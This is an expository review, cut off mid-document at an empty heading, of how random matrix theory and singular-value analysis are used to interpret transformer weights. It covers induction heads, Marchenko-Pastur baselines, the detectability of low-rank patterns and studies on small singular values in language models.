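# Random matrix theory and spectral methods for interpreting computation across the layers of neural networks

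## What would it mean to read a network's computation from its spectra?

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying it by a matrix. The entries of these matrices are the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically, and a large language model has billions of them, so the finished model comes with no description of the steps it carries out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps.

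Spectral methods break a matrix into directions and measure how strongly the matrix acts along each one. These measurements form the matrix's spectrum. Random matrix theory predicts the spectrum of a matrix whose entries are drawn at random. Training usually starts from such matrices, so the theory describes a network that has learned nothing, and any departure from its predictions after training may reflect learned structure. These departures are fairly easy to find, but using them to explain what the network computes is harder, because computation runs through many layers and depends on the input.

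### Layers, heads and the residual stream

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, and a last matrix converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. They also point out that none of its coordinates is special, because the model behaves exactly the same if every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is rotated in the same way. Individual weights therefore mean little, and it is natural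 to measure quantities that a rotation doesn't change, such as singular values.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues rewrote its arithmetic in terms of two matrices. The QK matrix, M, determines which positions the head reads from. If x is the vector at the current position and y is the vector at a position the head might read from, the head computes the score xᵀMy. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The OV matrix determines what the head copies from those positions. It multiplies each y, and the head adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at the current position. A layer runs several heads in parallel. Each works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream can have tens of thousands, so the QK and OV matrices are large but have low rank.

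Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which act on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a larger set of neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's dimension. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. With the attention weights held fixed, a head only multiplies by matrices, so the easiest way to analyze successive heads is to multiply their matrices into one. The nonlinear function in the MLP layers between them prevents this.

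Although the network is nonlinear, its response to small changes is approximately linear and is described by the Jacobian. This is the matrix of derivatives ∂h′/∂h, where h is the state at one layer and h′ is the state at a later one. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of h′ changes as coordinate j of h changes. For a layer that adds f(h) to the stream, the Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the derivative of f. The Jacobian across several layers is the product of the individual layers' Jacobians. Unlike a weight matrix, the Jacobian generally changes with the prompt.

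### The induction circuit

One of the best-understood mechanisms in transformers involves two attention heads. Suppose a text contains the name "Mrs Dalloway" and, some sentences later, the word "Mrs" again, and that each word is one token. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of "Dalloway" then stores the information that "Mrs" came before it. In a later layer, at the second "Mrs", an induction head compares the current token with the information stored at earlier positions. Its QK matrix gives a high score to the position of "Dalloway", where the two match, and its OV matrix copies "Dalloway" to the output, making it more likely to be the next word. The second step needs the result of the first, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models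 with at least two attention layers.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one, and it must raise that token's score. Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help, so a head that passes is following a rule that holds for any pair of tokens rather than using a stored list of common phrases.

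### Eigenvalues, singular values and effective rank

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix maps onto itself, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which the matrix multiplies it. Eigenvalues are most informative when a matrix is applied repeatedly, because n applications multiply the eigenvector by λⁿ. The singular value decomposition works for any matrix, square or not. It finds perpendicular input directions, called right singular vectors, that the matrix maps to perpendicular output directions, called left singular vectors. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the factors by which the matrix stretches the input directions.

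A matrix's eigenvalues and singular values can differ greatly. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has singular values of about 10.02 and 0.025, but both its eigenvalues are 0.5. It sends the vector (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), making it about ten times as long rather than halving it as the eigenvalues might suggest. Applying the matrix repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector, but (0, 1) still has a length of about 10 after two applications and 5 after four, and falls to about 0.2 only after ten. Matrices like this are non-normal, meaning that they have no full set of orthogonal eigenvectors (this one has only a single eigenvector direction). Because a network has a limited number of layers, such temporary amplification may matter more than the eventual decay.

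The difference between eigenvalues and singular values has caused errors in specialists' work too. Elhage and colleagues had to correct a diagram of how strongly the heads of one layer feed those of the next. For square matrices A and B, the products AB and BA have the same eigenvalues, so reordering a product can save a lot of computing time when calculating them. Their software used a similar shortcut for a quantity that depends on singular values, which reordering can change. The corrected diagram showed more connections, including those from a second early head to two induction heads that rely on it.

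The ordinary rank of a matrix counts the singular values that are not zero, however small they are. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, replaced the count with a measure that can take any value in between: convert the singular values into proportions, compute the entropy of those proportions, and take its exponential. With squared singular values the definition reads

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ².

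The result is 1 when one direction has all the weight, and k when k directions share it equally. The matrix in the example above has rank 2 but an effective rank barely above 1.

Roy and Vetterli used the singular values without squaring them, as does *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), which applies the measure to language models. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and ten singular values of 1 has an effective rank of about 1.7 with squaring and 6.3 without, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same exponent. Stable rank, a cruder measure, divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square and gives 1.1 here. *Spectral Weight Decay* avoids it because one dominant singular value can hide many active directions. The squared version of effective rank has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

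### Random matrices as a baseline

Even a matrix of pure noise has a largest singular value and a corresponding direction, so someone who looked only at trained weights could mistake either for a sign of learning. Avoiding this mistake requires a null model, which describes what one would measure if there were no learned structure. The usual null model for singular values is the Marchenko-Pastur law, which gives the range that the singular values of a large random matrix fill. Singular values within that range form the bulk, and those beyond it are outliers.

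*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) found that most singular values of trained networks follow the statistics of the random-matrix null model, and that only the singular vectors belonging to the largest singular values deviate from it. In transformers, *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports larger outliers in the query matrices, one of the two factors of the QK matrix, than in the matrices that write a head's output.

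Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to look for attention heads that copy. They combined a head's OV matrix with the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores. If the head copies, the combined matrix should raise the score of whichever token the head attends to, which tends to make its eigenvalues positive. A random matrix, the baseline for comparison, has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some of the tokens it supposedly copies. This can happen because the matrix need not be normal.

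### Three claims of rising strength

If an attention head's QK matrix has several singular values far above the random range, an analyst can conclude that training put something there, but the shape of the spectrum supports little more than that. Replacing the singular vectors with arbitrary ones would leave every singular value unchanged, yet the head would no longer match anything useful. Models with quite different spectra can also predict text about equally well. *Spectral Weight Decay* describes a penalty that pushes the weights towards low rank during training. In a language model with 257 million parameters, one setting of the penalty cut the mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss, the error on text held back from training, by only 1.10%.

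A bolder claim is that a particular singular direction shows what the matrix learned, for instance that the top direction of a QK matrix separates names from other words. Supporting this claim requires finding which inputs point along the direction and what effect this has. Superposition makes this harder. A network in superposition represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving the features directions that are not orthogonal. Because singular vectors are always orthogonal, one of them may blend several features.

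The most ambitious claim is that a later component uses what an earlier one wrote. A match between the directions the earlier component writes into and those the later one reads from is evidence for this. For the induction circuit, this predicts that the leading left singular vectors of the previous-token head's OV matrix should line up with the leading right singular vectors of the induction head's QK matrix.

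Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, tested it on a small transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLP layers. They trained it on random sequences in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens occurred twice. At intervals they took the top ten singular vectors from each side and measured the cosine between the best-aligned pair of directions in the two subspaces. The alignment stayed near the level that random weights give until around training step 2,000. It then jumped, and at the same time the model began to copy repeated segments of 25 tokens from a token distribution it had never seen in training.

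Song and colleagues also intervened in pretrained models, which provides stronger evidence than a coincidence in time. In GPT-2, they extracted 50 leading directions from the QK matrices of the induction heads and edited a quarter of all attention heads. Copying accuracy fell slightly when the edited heads could use only those directions, but heavily when they could use everything except those directions. However, the researchers had first picked out the heads by their attention patterns on repeated random tokens, so the alignment confirmed a mechanism they already had in mind rather than locating the circuit from spectra alone.

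### What a mechanistic explanation must add

Even a perfect match between two heads does not fully determine what the circuit does. If the early head had the same OV matrix but attended three tokens back instead of one, its alignment with the later head's QK matrix would be identical, but the circuit would copy the third word after "Mrs" instead of the next one. The early head's attention pattern determines which token the mark refers to, and the product of the two matrices does not include that pattern.

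Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering a network into decomposing it, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. They count a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets us predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets stricter requirements for the form of an explanation. It must refer to real entities inside the model, make testable predictions, and trace a causal chain step by step, so a statistical correlation does not qualify, however strong it is.

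*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires an explanation to match the model's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. This matters because different algorithms can produce the same output. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that a model which stores position information in the residual stream has a second way to perform induction, in which one head fetches the position of the earlier "Mrs" and a later head attends to the position after it. Both algorithms produce "Dalloway", but an explanation based on the wrong one will lead to wrong predictions about the effect of disabling a head.

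A mechanistic explanation identifies the internal variables a network computes, along with the inputs and operations that produce them, and predicts the effect of interventions. In the circuit described above, the variable is the identity of the preceding token. The previous-token head computes it by copying from one position back, and the induction head uses it to determine which positions to attend to. Elhage and colleagues checked the matching and copying steps in their two-layer model and found strongly positive eigenvalues for both in every induction head. They had selected these heads for the strength of their connection to the earlier layer, which alone gave no reason to expect positive eigenvalues.

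Evidence of this quality becomes scarcer as models grow. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times. For small attention-only models, they claim strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as a text goes on. For large models with MLP layers, they call the evidence correlational. They also chose a behavioural definition of induction heads because analysing weights and eigenvalues is much more complicated in those models. Song and colleagues later deleted heads in large models and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Removing 250 induction heads cut Llama2-70B's accuracy from 59% to 1%, while removing 250 random heads cut it to 50%. Llama3-70B's accuracy fell from 89% to 51% when induction heads were removed and to 87% when random heads were removed.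 The induction heads clearly matter to the answers, but we cannot learn from deletion what they contribute to a line of arithmetic.

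## What does random matrix theory predict for weights that have learned nothing?

For large matrices with independent random entries, random matrix theory predicts the range of the singular values, the gaps between them and the shape of the singular vectors. It also predicts how strong a learned pattern must be before it shows up in the spectrum.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Take a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n is no larger than m, and draw every entry independently from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found in 1967 what the spectrum of such a matrix looks like when the matrix is large. If n and m grow while their ratio stays fixed, the histogram of the singular values s approaches a fixed curve,

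p(s) = √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (π n σ² s),

which holds between the edges s₋ = σ(√m − √n) and s₊ = σ(√m + √n). Outside the edges the density is zero.

In an MLP layer that has 3072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, the second matrix has 768 rows and 3072 columns. With σ = 0.02, the edges of its singular value spectrum are 0.02 × (55.43 − 27.71) ≈ 0.55 and 0.02 × (55.43 + 27.71) ≈ 1.66. So before any training, the matrix already stretches some directions three times as much as others.

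The spread comes from chance overlaps between the rows. Each row has a length of about σ√m ≈ 1.11, and if the rows were exactly orthogonal, every singular value would be about 1.11. The cosine between two rows is typically only about 0.02, but there are almost 300,000 pairs, and their combined overlaps spread the singular values out. The effect grows as the matrix gets closer to square. A random 768 by 768 matrix with the same σ has singular values from 0 to 1.11, so a value near zero is normal, whereas in the rectangular matrix it would lie far below the bulk. Effective rank also depends on the matrix's shape, so it needs a baseline too. Under the law, the squared version is about 678 for the rectangular matrix and 466 for the square one, although both have rank 768.

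The exact distribution of the entries hardly matters. Thamm and colleagues note that Glorot initialization, a common method that draws weights from a uniform distribution, gives the same singular value distribution as Gaussian weights. It matters more that the entries are independent and have mean zero and the same finite variance. The entries of QK and OV matrices are not independent even in an untrained model, because each matrix is the product of two random matrices, so their spectra have a different shape.

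### Edges, gaps and directions

The Marchenko-Pastur law is exact only for infinitely large matrices. In a finite matrix, the largest singular value falls slightly above or below the edge, and the Tracy-Widom distribution describes by how much. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2005) gives the scale of these fluctuations for the squared singular values. For the singular values in the example, the scale is about 0.004, so even a value of 1.70 would be very hard to attribute to chance. Relative to the edge, the fluctuations shrink as m^(−2/3), so they matter more in small matrices. For a 64 by 768 matrix, of the kind found in a single attention head, the upper edge is 0.71 and the scale is about 0.005, which is three times as large relative to the edge as in the example.

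The gaps between neighbouring singular values follow a pattern of their own. To compare gaps from different parts of the spectrum, researchers first rescale the values so that the average gap is 1. For a random matrix, the probability density of a gap of size s is then close to the Wigner surmise,

P(s) = (π s / 2) exp(−π s² / 4).

The density falls to zero as s does, so neighboring singular values are rarely very close together. Fewer than 1% of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average, compared with almost 10% for points scattered independently along a line. The values are also regularly spaced over longer distances. In an interval expected to contain ten values, the variance of the count is about 0.9, compared with 10 for independent points. Thamm and colleagues use both statistics because they are universal, meaning that they are the same for a wide class of random matrices, whereas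 the density of the singular values depends on the type of matrix.

Random singular vectors have no preferred coordinates. Each entry of a unit-length singular vector with k coordinates behaves like a draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√k, a prediction called the Porter-Thomas distribution. On the 768-dimensional side of the example, the standard deviation is 0.036, so an entry of 0.2 would be more than five standard deviations from zero. One can test all the entries of a vector against the Gaussian, or summarize them by the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of their fourth powers. The ratio is 1 for a vector with a single nonzero entry, 1/k for one whose entries are all equal in size, and about 3/k for a random vector, or 0.004 here.

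A failed Porter-Thomas test shows that a direction favours some coordinates over others. This is informative on the MLP-neuron side of the matrix, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. It is less informative on the residual-stream side, where the coordinates have no special status. A learned direction there can be spread over all 768 coordinates and look random.

### Adding one learned pattern

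If training adds a single pattern to a random matrix X, the weights become X + θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and θ is the strength of the pattern. When the input is v, the pattern adds θu to the output. An analyst sees only the sum and tries to recover θ, u and v from its singular value decomposition.

Baik and colleagues found that this kind of recovery has a sharp limit. They studied covariance matrices computed from random samples of a population with extra variance in a few directions. If the extra variance is below a critical level, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk and fluctuates as it would without the extra variance. Above that level, it separates from the bulk. They proved this for complex-valued data and conjectured that the critical level is the same for real data. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*,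 worked out the corresponding result for real and complex rectangular matrices and calculated how far the observed singular vectors are from the true ones.

Their argument starts by asking when a number z above the noise edge can be a singular value of the sum. This requires a certain 2 by 2 matrix, built from X, u and v, to have determinant zero. Because u and v have no special relation to the noise, the entries of that matrix are close to averages over all directions, and the condition reduces to

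[(1/n) Σᵢ z/(z² − sᵢ²)] × [(1/m) Σⱼ z/(z² − sⱼ²)] = 1/θ².

The first sum runs over the n singular values of X. The second runs over the same values and a further m − n zeros. The left-hand side falls as z increases, so above the bulk it is never larger than its value at the edge, which is 1/(σ²√(nm)). If θ is small, 1/θ² exceeds this maximum and the equation has no solution. An outlier therefore appears only if

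θ > σ(nm)^(1/4).

In the example the threshold is 0.02 × (768 × 3072)^(1/4) ≈ 0.78. Writing a = σ²m and b = σ²n, a pattern above the threshold produces an outlier at

s = √((θ² + a)(θ² + b)) / θ.

The squared overlap between an observed and a true direction is the square of the cosine between them. In large matrices it approaches

1 − b(θ² + a) / (θ²(θ² + b)) for u, and 1 − a(θ² + b) / (θ²(θ² + a)) for v.

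Here a ≈ 1.229 and b ≈ 0.307. For a pattern of strength 1.11, θ² equals a, so the outlier appears at √(2 × 1.536) ≈ 1.75. The squared overlap is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for u and 1 − 0.625 = 0.375 for v. The table gives the results for other strengths.

| Strength of the pattern | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with u (768 coordinates) | Squared overlap with v (3072 coordinates) |
|---|---|---|---|
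| 0.50 | 1.66 (the noise edge) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.68 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 1.11 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| 2.00 | 2.37 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 4.00 | 4.19 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

An outlier is thus larger than the true strength of the pattern behind it, and the error is worst for weak patterns. The directions are even less reliable. At strength 1.11, the observed vectors are about 39 degrees away from u and 52 degrees away from v, even though the outlier is more than 20 Tracy-Widom units above the edge and clearly not noise. The error is larger for v because v has four times as many coordinates for noise to affect. Anyone who looks up which neurons dominate the observed version of v is therefore examining a vector that contains more noise than pattern.

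Solving the formula for θ corrects the strength, turning the observed 1.75 back into 1.11. The formulas also give the expected size of the error in the directions, but they can't be used to correct it. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, checked that the overlap formula works for matrices of realistic size. They hid two patterns in simulated noise and averaged over 100 random matrices. Even for 100 by 200 matrices, the predicted squared overlaps of 0.939 and 0.860 were within about 0.001 of the measured ones.

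When there are several patterns of different strengths, each behaves as if the others were absent. If two patterns are equally strong, we can estimate only the plane they span, because the individual singular vectors may point anywhere within it. The theory also assumes that the patterns are close to orthogonal and unrelated to the noise. A trained network may violate either assumption, because features in superposition are not orthogonal and what gradient descent learns depends on the random weights it started from.

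### Structure that leaves no outlier

A pattern of strength 0.7 is below the threshold, so the spectrum of the example matrix would show no outlier, and in the limit of large matrices the top singular vectors would have no overlap with the pattern. The pattern can still strongly affect the computation. When the input is v, the noise contributes an output of length 0.55, but this is spread over 768 dimensions, so its component along u is only about 0.02. The pattern contributes 0.7 along u, so a later component that reads from u receives a signal about 35 times as large as the noise.

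The two facts are compatible because a singular value decomposition finds the largest stretch over all possible directions. In pure noise that stretch is already 1.66, so a pattern has to be distinguished from the largest accidental stretch rather than a typical one. Someone who already suspects a particular u and v can instead compute uᵀWv directly, where W is the observed matrix. For directions chosen in advance, noise gives about 0.02, so even a pattern of strength 0.1 would stand out.

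Thamm and colleagues found hidden structure of this sort in networks trained to classify images into ten categories. They trained one network so that its weights barely moved from their starting values, a regime known as lazy learning. The spectrum of its second hidden layer stayed almost identical to the Marchenko-Pastur curve, and the layer's singular vectors passed the Porter-Thomas test. Yet the network classified 50.4% of test images correctly, and restoring that layer to its initial weights reduced the figure to 42.3%. The layer had learned something useful that none of the random-matrix tests could detect. According to Thamm and colleagues, the learned change was too small compared with the initial noise to affect the statistics of the whole matrix.

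They also describe a case in which even a large change would be invisible in the spectrum. Suppose one network, the student, learns to imitate another whose weights are random. If the student has the same architecture and learns perfectly, its weights will match every prediction of random matrix theory. A spectrum can therefore reveal learned structure only when the task leads to weights that differ from random ones. Thamm and colleagues argue that image classification is such a task, because the rule a network learns can be encoded in a low-rank matrix.

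Gap statistics are less sensitive still. The lazy network, a normally trained network and a third whose weights had moved much further all matched the random prediction for counts and for gaps between neighboring singular values, although their largest singular values clearly differed. So agreement with the Wigner surmise is weak evidence that a layer has learned nothing.

### Choosing a null model

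The example assumed a known σ, but training changes the scale of the weights, so the analyst has to decide what "random" means for a trained matrix. One choice is a matrix of independent entries whose variance is estimated from the trained weights. This null model preserves only the overall size of the entries, not their arrangement.

The simplest method is to estimate σ from the variance of all the entries. *Small Singular Values Matter* does this because training strongly regularized some of the matrices in the Llama language models. However, learned patterns also add to the variance. Suppose the example matrix contains one pattern of strength 10, which accounts for about a tenth of the sum of its squared entries. The estimated σ then rises from 0.020 to 0.021, and the upper edge rises from 1.66 to 1.75. The pattern of strength 1.11 also appears at 1.75, so the stronger pattern would hide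 it.

Fitting the variance to the bulk alone is safer, but the bulk has no agreed boundary. Thamm and colleagues fix the lower edge at the smallest observed singular value and fit the upper edge and the variance to the rest. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two other methods. One matches the eigenvalues in the bulk to their theoretical positions, and the other smooths the spectrum into a continuous curve before fitting. Both then add a small Tracy-Widom allowance to the upper edge. In one layer of an image classifier with 1024 singular values, 226 were above the threshold with the first method and 260 with the second. When the researchers removed everything below the threshold from all layers of another network, its accuracy was 76.3% with either method, so the choice made little difference to compression. The choice matters more for interpreting a particular direction near the edge.

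It is a strong assumption that all weights have the same variance. If training tripled all the outgoing weights of a tenth of the 3072 neurons and changed nothing else, the fitted null model would have its upper edge at about 2.2, while the actual spectrum would extend to about 2.9. The analyst would see many outliers, which would reflect a real difference in the size of neurons' weights but no learned pattern of directions.

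Another option is to shuffle the trained entries among all positions in the matrix. This keeps every value, including the extreme ones, and destroys the arrangement in rows and columns. It avoids assuming a distribution, and repeating the shuffle shows how much the largest singular value varies by chance. But learned patterns still contribute to the variance, so the dominant pattern in the example would raise the shuffled edge to 1.75 too.

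Shuffling can also leave outliers in the spectrum. A single large weight w acts as a rank-one pattern of strength |w| wherever the shuffle puts it, and in the example it produces an outlier if |w| exceeds 0.78. That is 39 standard deviations, whereas the largest of 2.4 million Gaussian entries would usually be about five. Entries with a heavy-tailed distribution can easily be that large. If their variance is infinite, the Marchenko-Pastur law does not hold, and a long tail in the spectrum may reflect only the sizes of individual weights. In that case the shuffled spectrum is a better baseline for the trained spectrum than a Marchenko-Pastur fit.

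Shuffling also preserves a nonzero mean. Adding μ to every entry adds a pattern of strength μ√(nm), with u and v spread evenly over all coordinates. In the example, a mean of 0.001, a twentieth of the standard deviation, gives a strength of 1.54 and produces an outlier at about 2.0. Subtracting the mean before the analysis removes this outlier.

Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, call outliers that survive shuffling Correlation Traps and trace them to unusually large matrix elements. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, count these traps by shuffling a layer's weights, fitting a Marchenko-Pastur curve and marking any eigenvalue that exceeds the edge by more than a Tracy-Widom allowance. They trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps. While its accuracy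 on new images was still improving, the shuffled matrices had no outliers. By the end, that accuracy had fallen and the first layer had an average of 7.5 outliers, or 2 with weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks the weights at every step. Prakash and Martin interpret the traps as a sign of overfitting, but they found both concentrated and diffuse ones, and their method doesn't determine what causes a given trap. Using the largest shuffled singular value as the cutoff in such a layer would miss any learned pattern below it. In the earlier *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), Prakash and Martin also test statistically whether the shuffled spectrum as a whole fits the curve, which helps identify layers where the null model has broken down.

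The most direct baseline is the model's own initial checkpoint, which contains the weights from before training and requires no fitting. This baseline keeps any structure that the designers built into the initialization. Few published models come with an initial checkpoint, but the developers of the language model Pythia released checkpoints from throughout training. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared Pythia's trained weights with its initial ones and found that some of the change was due to regularization. In the attention output matrices, the spectrum stayed close to random but its scale shifted.

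Such a shift can make noise look like learned structure and can also hide patterns that were learned. If weight decay halves the random part of the example matrix, the noise fills the range from 0.28 to 0.83. Shrunken noise below the original lower edge of 0.55 then looks like a departure from the initial state. A learned pattern of strength 1.11 would now appear at 1.28, far outside the new bulk, but a comparison with the initial range of 0.55 to 1.66 would classify it as random. Weight decay therefore makes the pattern easier to detect only if the analyst refits the variance.

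If the initial weights are available, they can also be subtracted from the final weights. Thamm and colleagues recommend this for lazy networks, where the learned change is small compared with the initial noise. In the difference, they found a random bulk and a low-rank part that carried relevant information. The difference still needs a null model, because training on small random batches adds its own noise. If weight decay has shrunk the initial weights, subtracting them at full size also leaves some of the initial noise in the difference, with its sign reversed.

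## Where do trained weights depart from randomness, and does it matter?

In the image classifiers that Thamm and colleagues studied in 2022, only the largest singular values and their vectors clearly departed from randomness. In language models, some matrices also depart from randomness among their smallest singular values, and removing values from inside the bulk can ruin a model, so an analyst can't assume that only the outliers matter.

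### Which matrices leave the bulk

The same researchers, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, studied transformers in *Small Singular Values Matter*, using BERT, an early language model from Google, Pythia with 410 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each layer of these models has four attention matrices, each of which stacks the matrices for all the heads in the layer. The query and key matrices contain the factors of each head's QK matrix, and the value and attention-output matrices contain the factors of each head's OV matrix. The MLP layer has an up-projection from the residual stream to the neurons and a down-projection back. Llama adds a gate projection, whose output multiplies that of the up-projection.

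An outlier by itself shows only that a matrix isn't random, so the researchers checked whether the outlying directions had anything to do with the data. They ran ordinary text through each model and computed the covariance matrix of the inputs to a layer. Its eigenvectors fⱼ are orthogonal directions along which the inputs vary without correlation. For each right singular vector vₖ of the weight matrix, they then computed the overlap

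Oₖ = maxⱼ (vₖ · fⱼ).

Two unrelated sets of directions would have an overlap of about 0.12 in 768 dimensions and 0.06 in 4096. In the up-projection of BERT's block 10, the overlap exceeded 0.5 beyond both edges of the bulk and was considerably lower inside it. The table shows which ends of the spectrum had outliers with raised overlap in block 10 of the other two models.

| Matrix | Pythia | Llama 3.1 |
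|---|---|---|
| Query | Large | Large |
| Key and value | Large | Large and small |
| Attention output | Neither | Neither |
| Up-projection | Large and small | Large and small |
| Gate projection | Not present | Large and small |
| Down-projection | Large and small | Neither |

The pattern varies somewhat with depth. In Pythia's block 15, the largest singular directions of the attention-output matrix overlap with the data, while the smallest singular directions of the down-projection matrix don't. Pythia's value matrix also has many more large singular values in block 20 than in block 2, which the researchers attribute to stronger gradients near the output.

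Matrix shape explains part of the table. Pythia's query, key and value matrices are square, so the bulk of their singular values reaches down to zero and no singular value can fall below it. In Llama, groups of heads share keys and values, which makes those two matrices 1024 by 4096 and gives their bulk a lower edge well above zero.

In Pythia's published checkpoints, the singular directions of the weight matrices do not overlap with the data before training, because both the weights and the activations are random. After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, the directions with large singular values already overlap with the data in every matrix type. The attention-output matrix later loses most of this overlap, while the overlap in the query, key and value matrices keeps growing. In the up- and down-projections, the directions with the smallest singular values align with the data only later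 in training.

### Why a small singular value might matter

Setting a singular value σ to zero changes the matrix's output by σ times the input's component along the corresponding right singular vector. Suppose training pushes one singular value of the earlier example matrix down to 0.4, below the bulk, in a direction where inputs typically have a component of 5. Removing it changes the output by 2, whereas removing a value of 1.1 from the middle of the bulk changes the output by only 1.1 if inputs have a component of 1 along its direction. So a small singular value may belong to a prominent direction in the data that the layer has learned to shrink but not remove.

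Weight decay could also produce a small singular value with a high overlap. If the inputs hardly vary along some direction, no gradient maintains the weights that read from it, and weight decay gradually shrinks them. The overlap can still be high because Oₖ ignores how much variance the matching eigenvector has. Oₖ therefore can't distinguish a direction that the model suppresses from one whose weights have merely decayed. Removing the direction can distinguish them, because it should have little effect in the second case.

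Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each weight matrix in Pythia by size, divided them into ten equal groups and set one group to zero in all matrices of a given type. They then measured the increase in perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity most in every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, the increase shrank steadily as the removed values got smaller, and the attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall. In the up- and down-projections, however, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing groups from the middle, so the low outliers in these matrices contribute to the model's predictions.

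### The dispute over small singular values

Sharma, Ash and Misra reported in *The Truth Is in There* (2023) that language models sometimes performed better after small singular values were removed from selected layers. Hsu and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on compressing language models, found small singular values to be essential. *Small Singular Values Matter* suggests that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task, could explain the difference. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their models before compressing them, whereas Sharma and colleagues tested models without additional fine-tuning. Small singular values might therefore become important only when a model is fine-tuned.

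Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They divided the singular values of every matrix except the embeddings into ten groups by size, and removed one group either before or after fine-tuning. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the error bars of five training runs, but removing it afterwards caused a sharp drop. Removing the largest tenth afterwards brought accuracy close to guessing. The 2025 NeurIPS version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups.

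The experiment has a weakness, because only a model that loses part of its spectrum before fine-tuning can repair the damage during fine-tuning. The result would look much the same if the small singular values had been equally important all along but easy to replace. A third condition that removes them after fine-tuning and then briefly retrains the model would help test this explanation.

The Pythia results also fit the reconciliation poorly, because that model depended on the smallest singular values in its MLP layers before any fine-tuning. The conflict with Sharma and colleagues may result from differences in what each group removed and measured. A change confined to a few layers can improve the answers to one kind of question while making the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and perplexity on a large collection of books would reflect only the second effect. Staats and colleagues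 also suggest, without testing it, that the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm may rely on small singular values, so compression could undo it.

Work on compression also shows the limits of treating everything inside the bulk as noise. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026) pruned an image classifier that started with an accuracy of 85.11%, retraining it for one epoch after each round. With half the weights set to zero, accuracy was 81.67% when they removed the smallest weights and 82.57% when they pruned the part of each matrix below the Marchenko-Pastur edge. With 70% set to zero, the figures were 67.44% and 71.53%, so the edge does help to find dispensable weights. But a third method, which used the Marchenko-Pastur fit only to decide how much to prune in each layer and then restored the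 most useful entries, kept accuracy at 77.94%. They conclude that removing everything below the edge is too coarse.

In *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, Ettori (2026) took the opposite approach and kept only the outlying directions of a model's activations. The reduced BERT had 80.9% fewer parameters and, after retraining, scored 1.8% higher on average across three language tasks. This is an intervention, but retraining again makes the result hard to interpret, because the smaller model may have learned to use whatever directions it was left with.

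### Damage without learning

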